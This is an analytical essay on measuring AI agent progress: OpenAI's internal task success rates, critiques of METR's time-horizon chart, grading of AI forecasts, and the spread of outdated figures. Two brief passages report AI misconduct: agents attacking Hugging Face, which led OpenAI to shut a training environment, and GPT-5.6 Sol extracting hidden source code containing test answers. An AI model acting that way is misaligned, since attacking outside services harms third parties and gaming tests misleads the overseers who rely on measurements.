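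An independent measurement has to use tasks from people's jobs, because test designers tend to pick tasks that a computer can score. It also has to cover more than one date, because a single measurement gives a level but no growth rate. OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work come closest to meeting both conditions.

### How OpenAI measured its agents

OpenAI published its first results in September 2026. They cover requests that members of its research organisation made to coding agents, including staff who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI agent judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI grouped tasks by how long it estimated a human would take, but didn't measure those times.

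In this first series, a task could count as a success even if the researcher had stepped in. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. OpenAI's November update gave estimates for agents working on their own.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

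Success varied widely by kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The rows for communication, analysis and research infrastructure cover broad categories, while the others cover specific tasks.

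| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

Programming is one of the areas where test scores have risen fastest, so based on those scores, you would expect the last row to be near the top.

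OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers ask agents to do. Suppose researchers gave agents only two kinds of work, monitoring and serving code, and agents succeeded more often at monitoring. If monitoring rose from 30% of the tasks to 50%, overall success would rise from 41% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. In September OpenAI also wrote that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time. If tasks also became harder for their length, the figures would understate progress.

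OpenAI's figures also warrant caution because the company is grading its own product and its research staff are not typical users of AI. But the figures are less flattering than the benchmark results, so OpenAI probably did not inflate them much.

### Naam's comparison

In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam used these figures to argue, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, that METR's chart and the forecasts based on it are badly misleading about real work. He estimated that, 80% of the time, agents complete tasks of about 16 minutes in OpenAI's own research and about nine minutes in Google's. Google had published a similar chart, covering a single period, when it released Gemini 4 Argon.

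He then estimated what METR's chart would imply for the same models. METR hasn't published horizons for all of them, so he used a rule of thumb based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled about once for every five index points. The resulting horizons were nearly nine hours at OpenAI, 33 times longer than the real one, and about six hours at Google, 41 times longer.

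Naam also argued that the gap is widening. He wrote that OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools that agents use, which narrowed the gap. He says the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

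### How large is the gap?

Part of the 33-fold gap comes from converting index scores into time horizons. According to Naam, METR's longest measured horizon at 80% success is about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times longer than 16 minutes, so using the measured horizon instead of the index would reduce the gap from 33-fold to 15-fold. The index is also imprecise: Epoch AI's 90% range for Claude Fable 5 is 6.5 points wide, which at five points per doubling is a factor of 2.5 in the horizon.

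A conversion like this also assumes that equal steps on the index are equal steps in ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. The same applies to minutes, since Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than its two-minute tasks. If this is also true of tasks at OpenAI and Google, a small improvement in ability could raise the 80% horizons there from nine minutes to half an hour, and a 33-fold gap in minutes could correspond to a much smaller gap in ability.

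The biggest uncertainty is whose working speed the task times reflect. METR timed skilled professionals who were new to the task. Someone who works on the same code every day would be faster, and Naam cites an estimate that they could be up to ten times faster. At that speed, METR's four-hour tasks would take an insider 24 minutes, only 1.5 times the 16 minutes at OpenAI. But this adjustment applies only if OpenAI's classifier estimated the time an insider would need, and in its September post OpenAI says only that the classifier estimated the time "a human" would take.

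Naam's range of 33 to 41 is therefore better read as an upper estimate of the gap in ability than as a central one. Horizons on real work are still very likely shorter, because even after the full tenfold adjustment METR's four-hour figure is 1.5 times longer than OpenAI's, and that comparison leaves out any progress since Mythos Preview.

The gap is also smaller at a success rate of 50%. Fitting METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's two October figures, placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the middle of each group on a logarithmic scale), gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of other press reports, reports that METR measured recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about one work week on its new tasks. If that means 40 hours at METR's usual 50% success rate, the gap is about 18-fold before any adjustment for insiders.

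### Is the gap growing?

OpenAI's results on its two groups of tasks show, without curve-fitting, that agents improved quickly. In October, agents succeeded on 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks, compared with 23% of tasks half as long in March. At those success rates, the length of task agents could complete more than doubled in seven months.

Fitting METR's curve to both months gives more detail. The last row of the table applies Naam's rule of thumb to OpenAI's internal version of the capability index, which has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

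| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon at OpenAI | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6x | 5 months |
| 80% horizon at OpenAI | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3x | 19 months |
| Horizon implied by the index | | | 3.8x | 3.7 months |

Naam is right that real horizons at OpenAI grew more slowly than the index implies. The size of the gap depends on the success rate. At 50%, horizons doubled every five months, which is between the 143-day and 207-day doubling times in METR's founding paper. At 80%, growth was far slower than any rate METR has published.

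The 80% row is much less reliable than the 50% row, because it extends a curve fitted to tasks of two hours or more down to tasks of a quarter of an hour. The October figure matches Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, because he first adjusted OpenAI's figures upwards. His comparison also covers only four months, about one doubling on METR's faster trend. During those months OpenAI shut down its training environment after its agents attacked Hugging Face, then restored it with tighter restrictions, so teams had to change how they worked.

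In METR's tests, the 80% horizon has risen along with the 50% horizon. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* described the 80% chart as having the same general shape at a much lower level. At OpenAI, the two horizons grew at different rates because agents improved more on tasks that were longer by March's measure than equal growth required, which flattened the fitted curve.

Impossible requests could produce the same pattern. Suppose 15% of researchers' requests were impossible for any agent because the request was unclear or a tool was broken. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent would have to complete 94% of the possible ones. On a curve as flat as October's, the tasks an agent completes 94% of the time are about an eighth as long as those it completes 80% of the time. The 80% horizon would then depend heavily on the share of impossible requests, and it could stay short even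 as agents became much more capable. The size of Naam's adjustment therefore matters more than any other choice in his comparison at 80%.

Google's figure can't help to settle the question, because it covers only one period.

### What METR had already warned

METR made many of these points before Naam did. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that introduced the chart, said AI was improving very rapidly "in some sense" but that it was unclear how this corresponded to real-world impact. It noted AI agents couldn't reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant.

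The founding paper, as quoted by Witkin, listed several systematic differences between METR's tasks and real ones. METR's tasks must be automatically scorable, which excludes many open-ended ones. None involves working with other agents, and few involve limited resources or penalties for mistakes.

According to Kwa's note, the time horizon for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen was 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, a gap at least as large as the one Naam later found. Pricier freelance software jobs presumably take longer, but OpenAI found that a job's price didn't predict whether a model would succeed at it, and Kwa didn't know why.

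He also pointed out that developers can train their models on any task a computer can grade. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to make its gradable tasks more realistic than the ones developers train on, which he said is hard. If developers do more of this training each year, the gap between benchmark scores and real ability will widen, and the benchmark trend would overstate the growth rate of real ability as well as its level.

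### Tasks that need judgement

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues tested some work that a computer can't grade. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the results. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results, but said understanding them would take much more work.

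These tests measure ability at one point in time, so they can't show whether judgement is improving more slowly than coding until METR repeats them with later models. A test that every model fails also doesn't show which models came close.

METR had tried a different approach in July, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that human contributors need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

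Six AI models each started from a highly optimised version of the program and could spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

The highest figure, $3,300, would pay for 22 hours of human work at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour. Because the measure includes the cost of computing and gives credit for partial progress, this doesn't mean the best model has a 22-hour time horizon. But it suggests that the newest models can do some real research more cheaply than people, at least on a small scale and where improvement can be measured by timing the program.

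### What the published projections claimed

If time horizons on real work are 33 times shorter than METR's but grow just as fast, they reach any given length about five doublings later. That is a constant delay of 20 months if horizons double every four months, or almost three years at METR's original doubling time of 207 days. If they also grow more slowly, the delay gets longer every year.

Most of what METR published was about its own tasks, including the two results Kwa still defended: the slope of the trend and the date for a 167-hour horizon. Neither result depends on how hard real work is, so Naam's evidence about the level doesn't contradict them.

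But the founding paper's abstract makes a claim about real work, that AI will automate many month-long software tasks by March 2030. This projection depends on the level as well as the growth rate, so METR's caution about its tasks doesn't exempt it from being checked against real work.

OpenAI's data allow a rough check of that claim. The real horizon would have to double 6.2 times to go from 2.2 hours to 167 hours, so the date it reaches 167 hours depends on how fast it grows from October 2026.

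| Success rate | Doubling time | Real horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 months, as at OpenAI since March | May 2029 |
| 50% | 207 days, METR's original trend | April 2030 |
| 80% | 5 months | August 2030 |
| 80% | 19 months, as at OpenAI since March | Around 2041 |

Only the date in the first row meets the deadline, though the second misses it by a month. These dates extrapolate seven months of one company's data several years ahead, and a month-long project usually requires working with other people, which neither METR's tasks nor OpenAI's figures measure well, so the five-year claim remains unresolved. Anyone judging it in 2030 will first have to decide how often an AI must succeed at a task before the task counts as automated, because the abstract doesn't specify this.

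## Comparing the record with other forecasters of AI progress

To know whether they would have done better by trusting someone else, readers need to compare the projections with other forecasts, not just count how many held. Missing half the time is a poor record on easy questions but a good one on questions that almost everybody got wrong. Since the end of 2024, several groups have published forecasts about AI and later graded them, so outsiders can now compare trend projections with the judgement of people who follow the field closely.

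### What a fair comparison needs

Two forecasts are comparable if they predict the same quantity and were made on the same date with the same information. In late 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey of forecasts for 2025. It shows how easily forecasts can fail to meet these conditions.

The survey asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (December's revenue multiplied by twelve). Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her AI forecasts, answered $17 billion, and the outcome was about $30.5 billion. Cotra later noticed that she had read the question as asking for the whole year's revenue, which was about $17 billion. A grader could therefore call her answer nearly exact or far too low, depending on the reading. Cotra decided the misreading hadn't mattered, because she had reached her answer by multiplying the survey's figure for 2024.

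The date of a forecast matters just as much. Cotra registered hers on 13 December 2024, when the best score on FrontierMath was about 2%. A week later OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24%, so anyone who made a forecast after that had an easier question.

The survey's own information was also out of date. The survey put the three companies' starting revenue at $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but their combined revenue at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Forecasters who expected revenue to triple would have predicted $14 billion from the first figure and $19 billion from the second.

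### The 2025 survey

The survey drew 421 forecasters, mostly through posts on X and AI Digest's newsletter. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios and forecasts of AI progress. Most respondents had worked or studied in AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The respondents were enthusiasts with unusually high expectations, so they don't represent experts in general.

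| Question for the end of 2025 | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, coding | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cyber security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
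| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was very close on two of the five benchmarks. On Cybench it was 20 points too low. According to Epoch AI, many respondents reasoned that the test was hard instead of extending its past scores, which suggests that trend lines would have done better. Some also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. On SWE-bench Verified the median was too high, partly because respondents expected scores to rise quickly to the ceiling of around 90%.

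After publishing its analysis, Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which increased the median forecast's error from 6 percentage points to 13.

The survey also asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings in four areas. OpenAI removed one area, persuasion, and raised its ratings in the other three. The median respondent had given 60% for cyber security, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. These forecasts can be graded with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. The median forecasts averaged 0.26, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Being on the right side of 50% for two of the three questions is therefore not an impressive record, though three questions are too few to prove anything about skill.

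Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, so accuracy over one year gives little reason to trust either group's long-run view. Cotra ranked third of the 421 respondents, despite being off by almost half on revenue and overestimating nearly every benchmark.

### How AI 2027 scored

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems automate coding early in 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of the year. Early in 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025. For each measure, it estimated how fast actual progress had been relative to the scenario, where 1x means on pace and 0.5x means half as fast.

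AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Some of the individual results were:

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |

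The time horizon forecast is hard to score because the group made a mistake in the graph it originally shared. METR's 80% horizon grew at 0.66x the pace shown in that graph, but at 1.04x the pace that the group's model actually produced. A reader who saw the graph in 2025 would have expected much faster progress than the model implied.

The overall figure depends on how the group combined its results. It averaged across categories of prediction because 7 of its 15 predictions were about computing power and it didn't want them to dominate. A plain average of the 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

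The group used the grade to adjust its dates. The scenario's year of rapid progress runs from 1.75 to 2.75 years after publication. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives a period from late 2027 to mid-2029. Using the 84% average instead would have given about May 2027 to July 2028, so the choice of average moves the end by a year. By July 2026 the group had raised its estimate of the pace to about 75%, which gives August 2027 to December 2028.

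Comparing AI 2027 with the survey on SWE-bench Verified is fairer than most comparisons, since both sets of forecasters could have known that the best score was 72%. AI 2027's forecast was 10.5 points too high about four months after publication, and the survey's median was 7 points too high after a year.

### From too fast to too slow

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would give up all its human programmers to keep moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This was partly because of the faster doubling time and partly because he had cut the 80% horizon he thought such a system needed from three years to one. That requirement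 is a judgement that cannot be derived from a trend line.

In August the group acknowledged that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to automated coding (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). It added two other ways to set the requirement for automated coding, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on revenue, and its forecast dates barely changed.

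The dates moved again after METR estimated on 5 November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a 1.7x speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this speed-up had come five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance that an AI system would replace all of a company's human researchers before 2029. Now they all thought this was likely to happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

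The 65% grade covered many measures, so being five months ahead on one doesn't reverse it. METR's range for the overall acceleration is also wide, from 1.3x to 3x. At the lower end, the same calculation gives a speed-up of only 1.2x, which might not be ahead of the scenario. Outsiders can't narrow the range because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

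If METR's central estimate is right, experts were too cautious. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x this year, and that METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration either. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, where AI systems improve AI systems.) Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5x six weeks earlier, but it had access to its unreleased models, and Greenblatt presumably didn't.

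Ramez Naam thinks that forecasts such as AI 2027 erred in the other direction, though in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* he calls many of the forecasters' predictions "stunningly accurate". Both sides can be right, because METR's estimate is based on test scores, while Naam's evidence from OpenAI and Google is based on real work.

### Cotra's 24 hours

On 14 January 2026 Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. She put the 20th percentile at 15 hours and the 80th at around 40, though she doubted that METR could measure a horizon that long.

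In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explained her forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by December. The longest horizon at the time of the forecast was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and extending that trend gave somewhat under 20 hours. She raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up recently.

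The table extends different doubling times from Opus 4.5's release to 31 December 2026, which is 402 days.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | METR's 2025 paper, since 2019 | 19 hours |
| 174 days | Implied by Cotra's median | 24 hours |
| 143 days | METR's 2025 paper, models from 2024 | 34 hours |
| 109 days | January 2026, since 2024, old tasks | 62 hours |
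| 89 days | January 2026, since 2024, new tasks | 122 hours |

Cotra couldn't have used the last two rows, because METR (2026) published those rates on 29 January, two weeks after her forecast. Of the rates METR had already published, the 143-day one would have given a higher median than hers, but METR trusted it less.

On 5 March, by then working at METR, she called her forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a level that her implied rate wouldn't have reached until July. She didn't take the estimate literally because its interval was very wide, and she gave more weight to the underlying results. Of the 19 test tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the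 year, if anyone could measure it.

Traders had been even more cautious. At the start of February, Mantic, which mirrors a question from the play-money prediction market Manifold, showed a 5% chance of a horizon above 50 hours. METR had already published its new rates by then, and extending either of the ones in the table would have given a horizon above 50 hours. But the question depended on METR's published figure, so the traders may have been betting that METR wouldn't be able to measure such a long horizon.

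Cotra's forecast is still open, but its median now looks too low. According to press reports, GPT-6 Astra's time horizon on METR's new tasks is one work week. If that means 40 hours at a 50% success rate, the record is already at the top of her range. Astra came out 283 days after Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 4.8 hours, so the implied doubling time is about 93 days. Four more months at that rate would bring the record to roughly 97 hours, close to her revised guess. This check is rough because the 4.8-hour and 40-hour results come from different sets of tasks. Cotra had expected METR to need new tasks and wrote in January that she wasn't "thinking too hard" about the effect.

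Anyone grading these forecasts will also have to decide how to count runs in which a model cheated. METR (2026) reported in June that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to exploit the tests. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting such runs as successes rather than failures lengthens the measured time horizon.

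The choice of tasks can matter even more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* includes a forecast that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50% horizon of "years to decades" on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. This is compatible with Cotra's forecast of 24 hours, which is for METR's less precisely specified tasks.

Cotra's forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index was also close to a pure trend extrapolation. She started from 154 points, noted growth of 15.5 points a year and forecast 169 for the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's 166 in September was slightly ahead of that path. Epoch AI changed the index's method in November, so comparing the final score with her forecast will need care.

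### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys panels of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The median expert expected the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was already close to that in May.

The experts' median forecast was reasonable given the earlier trends. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 27 minutes in November 2025. Doubling every 207 days would have brought the record to 1.7 hours by the end of 2026, and doubling every 143 days, the faster rate in METR's paper, would have brought it to 3.2 hours. The experts' median was close to the second figure, and progress exceeded both.

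### The biological anchors model

Cotra's best-known forecast, from 2020, was of when AI would match human abilities. Her "biological anchors" model estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using comparisons such as the computing done by a human brain, and then projected how soon developers would have that much. The result centred on the 2050s, but by 2022 she had moved her own estimate to 2040.

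Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a later check of Cotra's model by John Crox, who replaced its inputs with Epoch AI's data. In the model, effective training compute (the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) grew 3.6x a year, compared with 10.7x using Epoch AI's data. Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computing were close, but she left out the growing length of training runs and assumed that algorithms improved 1.3x a year, while Epoch AI estimated 3x. The error about algorithms accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

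The assumed growth rate has a large effect on the forecast date. If effective compute has to grow a trillionfold, that takes about 22 years at 3.6x a year and about 12 years at 10.7x. A 2023 successor to Cotra's model had given 2043, and Crox got 2030 by putting Epoch AI's numbers into it.

Her estimate for algorithms came mostly from one study of image classifiers, which found that the computing needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, a 1.7x improvement a year. She judged that progress towards human-level AI would be slower than progress on a narrow test and lowered the rate to 1.3x. Without this adjustment, she would have forecast that effective compute would grow about 4.7x a year, which closes around a quarter of the gap but is still far too slow. She had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

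Epoch AI's 3x is also an estimate rather than an observed outcome. Its later estimate was 6x, so the size of Cotra's error depends on which estimate the grader uses. The forecast date can't be graded yet, because nobody has built the system the model was about.

### Trend lines against judgement

The table sets the plain trend beside the human forecast for quantities where both exist. Where METR's paper offered two doubling times, both appear.

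| Quantity | Plain trend | Judgement | Outcome or latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 1.7 or 3.2 hours | 3.4 hours, expert panel | Close to 3.4 hours by May |
| 50% horizon, end of 2026 | 19 or 34 hours | 24 hours, Cotra | About 40 hours, from press reports |
| Three companies' revenue, end of 2025 | $14 or $19 billion, at 3x a year | $16 billion, survey median | $30.4 billion |
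| Algorithmic progress a year | 1.7x | 1.3x, Cotra | About 3x, Epoch AI in 2024 |

Forecasts from both judgement and trend extrapolation were too low on every row. Judgement beat the long-run trend on time horizons, where people noticed that growth might have sped up, but it did no better than a line through recent models. It did worse than the trend on algorithms. The two were about equally wrong on revenue, where the correct starting figure would have helped an analyst more than any expertise.

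Forecasters overestimated the wider world's response to AI. The survey's median forecast for public concern was about three times too high, and the AI Futures Project expected investors to value the leading company at $500 billion months before they did. SWE-bench Verified is the main benchmark on which forecasters overestimated progress.

The same surge in AI coding ability after 2024 probably drove both horizons and much of the revenue, so the four rows aren't independent tests. Some trend projections were too fast. Epoch AI's dates for running out of high-quality text were too early, and extending its growth rates from GPT-4 gave too early a date for the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Those projections were about training data and compute, while most of the ones that were too slow were about what models could do.

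## Tracing superseded figures in the news and in policy

Epoch AI and METR publish revisions on their own websites, but the old figures stay in newspaper archives, wikis and reports, where other writers copy them. In 2026 some pages still gave a growth rate for AI computing that probably dates from 2018. Tracing superseded figures shows which version of a projection readers saw.

### How to follow a figure

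Tracing a superseded figure starts with the date it was replaced, normally the day its author published a new one. That date is sometimes debatable. In January 2026 METR published shorter doubling times for recent years but kept its long-run figure of about seven months, so the old figure was superseded only as a measure of the current pace. OpenAI never replaced its estimate that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months, but Sevilla and colleagues published a slower rate in 2022, which writers could have used from then on.

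The search for later uses has to cover every way the number can be written. A doubling time of 3.4 months is equivalent to 103 days, or growth of 11.5x a year, and OpenAI described it as roughly a factor of ten each year.

For each use, the tracer records when the page was written. A news story from June 2024 that is still online in 2026 counts as a 2024 use. Wiki entries often have no date, but a saved copy at least shows what readers saw on a particular day. The tracer then sorts the uses.

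| Category | Test |
|---|---|
| Current | The figure was the latest one when the writer used it |
| Outdated but dated | A newer figure existed, but the page gives the year or period of the old one |
| Outdated and presented as current | A newer figure existed, and nothing on the page warns the reader |
| Garbled | The source never contained the figure, or the page attaches it to a different quantity |

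A few traced examples show what can happen to a figure but not how often it happens, because searching for an old number turns up the pages that repeat it and misses those that switched to the new one. Measuring how often would take a random sample of everything that cites Epoch AI or METR.

### Two projections that both mention 2026

In June 2024, Epoch AI replaced its 2022 projection of when text would run out, and the Associated Press covered the new projection on 6 June. The second sentence of the story, by Matt O'Brien, gives the range of 2026 to 2032. It leaves out the central date of 2028, the 80% confidence attached to the range and the condition that current trends continue.

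Outlets that ran the story used different headlines. PBS used "as early as 2026", the early end of the range. That is accurate, but an 80% interval leaves only about a 10% chance that the event comes before the interval starts, so 2026 was far from the most likely date. *Fortune* ran the same text as *The AI gold rush is hitting a 'bottleneck'* (O'Brien, 2024), and left the date out of its headline but warned of possible "disaster for Google and Meta". Nobody in the story predicts a disaster, and one researcher it quotes doubts that developers need ever larger models.

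*Fortune* also added a subheading about a "2- to 8-year cliff", which was right in June 2024. The page was still online in May 2026, surrounded by that week's news, and a reader who counted from that date would have got 2028 to 2034.

The year 2026 is also easy to misread because it appears in both projections. In the 2022 projection it was the latest date for running out of high-quality text, and in the 2024 projection it was the earliest date for running out of a much larger stock of text. Someone who remembered only the year would miss that the central date had moved by four years.

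The 2022 version was still in use in January 2026, when the entry on Epoch AI in the EA Crux Project, an online wiki, put the exhaustion of high-quality text in the "mid-2020s" and its stock at about 10 trillion tokens. Both figures match the 2022 paper. The same entry lists an update to Epoch AI's data projections among the developments of 2024, so whoever compiled it knew of a newer version but did not update the table.

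By February 2026 a similar entry on Longterm Wiki gave the newer range of 2026 to 2032. The two entries share a sentence word for word, so one probably derives from the other. The Longterm Wiki entry described the 300 trillion tokens as high-quality text, although that figure also counts repeated use in training.

Silicon Canals, a technology news site, got this right in a short article. It gave the range with its 80% level, the condition about recent trends and the 90% interval for the stock. It also explained that training smaller models on more text could bring the date forward to 2027.

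### The seven-month doubling after January 2026

On 29 January 2026 METR estimated that the time horizon of AI models had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Many headlines that spring still used the older figure of seven months. That was fair as an average since 2019, which was 196 days on both the old tasks and the new ones, but it was out of date as a measure of how fast AI was improving in 2026.

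Even as an average, "seven months" is imprecise, because 196 days would normally round to six months. Over five years, a time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 380-fold, compared with about 640-fold if it doubles every 196 days.

Several pages mixed figures from different dates. AI Directory, which lists AI tools, summarised a *New York Times* article about METR's chart. According to the summary, some models could do tasks of more than 14 hours by early 2026, and "current models" succeed about half the time on tasks of about one hour. The 14-hour figure matches METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 before the March correction lowered it to 12, and the one-hour figure matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was a year older. A reader could not tell from the summary which figure describes the best AI systems.

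*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*, from April 2026, looks like an automated summary of a blog post. It lists time horizons of two seconds for GPT-2 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. That is 14.4 doublings in seven years, or one every 5.8 months, rather than the seven months in the headline. The summary also describes the latest models as "solving 8-hour expert tasks in under two hours", which mistakes the time horizon for the AI's working speed.

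*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), an academic paper, changed the quantity in a different way, by converting METR's seven-month doubling time into AI systems becoming "over three times more capable each year" and 1,000 times more capable within six years. The arithmetic is correct, but METR's result is about the length of software tasks, and a model that can handle tasks three times as long isn't three times as capable in any sense that METR has defended.

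*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers by foxphilip, used the figures more fairly. It gave both the seven-month doubling time and a faster one of about 3.5 months since 2024, and warned that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was noisy. But it still mixed older and newer figures. Its forecast that AI would manage a week's work in 2028, a month's in 2029 and a year's in 2031 fits the trend line in METR's 2025 paper. At the same seven-month rate, starting from 12 hours in February 2026 would put each date about a year earlier.

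Epoch AI's unrelated seven-month figure for chips added to the confusion. In January, the site that published the April summary had run the headline *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026). Seven months remained Epoch AI's latest figure until October, when it reported a doubling time of nine months for new capacity since 2024.

*This AI Chart Will Shock You*, from the investor newsletter Wide Moat Research, used the same seven-month figure and pointed to an "inflection point around early 2024", when the curve on Epoch AI's chart turns steeply upwards. Any exponential curve seems to turn steeply upwards somewhere when plotted on a linear scale. According to Epoch AI, growth in the computing power of new chips had actually slowed at that point.

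### From 3.4 months to 100 days

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the analysis behind the 3.4-month figure, warned that past trends can't show how long a trend will continue. OpenAI aimed for estimates that were right within a factor of two or three for each model. It measured the computation used to train a single model, which it said "differs greatly from total bulk compute".

*Intelligent Computing* (2022), a survey paper, later gave a similar figure without those warnings. The paper states that the computing power AI requires doubles every 100 days and grows more than a millionfold in five years. Doubling every 100 days for five years gives growth of only about 310,000x, which is very close to the 300,000x in OpenAI's title. This suggests that the 100 days is OpenAI's 103 rounded, but the paper's wording doesn't prove it.

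Ammanath (2024) wrote in *How to manage AI's energy demand*, an April 2024 article on the World Economic Forum's website, that the computing power needed to sustain AI's rise was doubling roughly every 100 days. The six-month estimate was already two years old. The article also put growth in AI's energy use at 26% to 36% a year. A 100-day doubling time means growth of 12.6x a year, so for both rates to describe the same activity, each unit of electricity would have to deliver nine or ten times as much computing as the year before. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips grows only about 1.5x a year.

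Other pages then repeated the figure:

- Kemene, Valkhof and Greene-Dewasmes (2024), in *AI and energy*, used it on the same website. A later update added ChatGPT's 400 million weekly users and the Chinese developer DeepSeek but kept the 100 days.
- Jassem (2024), in *Chart of the week*, repeated it in a newspaper that November. Ammanath had written that a tenfold improvement in model "efficiency" could require 10,000 times more computing power, and in the newspaper this became a tenfold increase in model "development".
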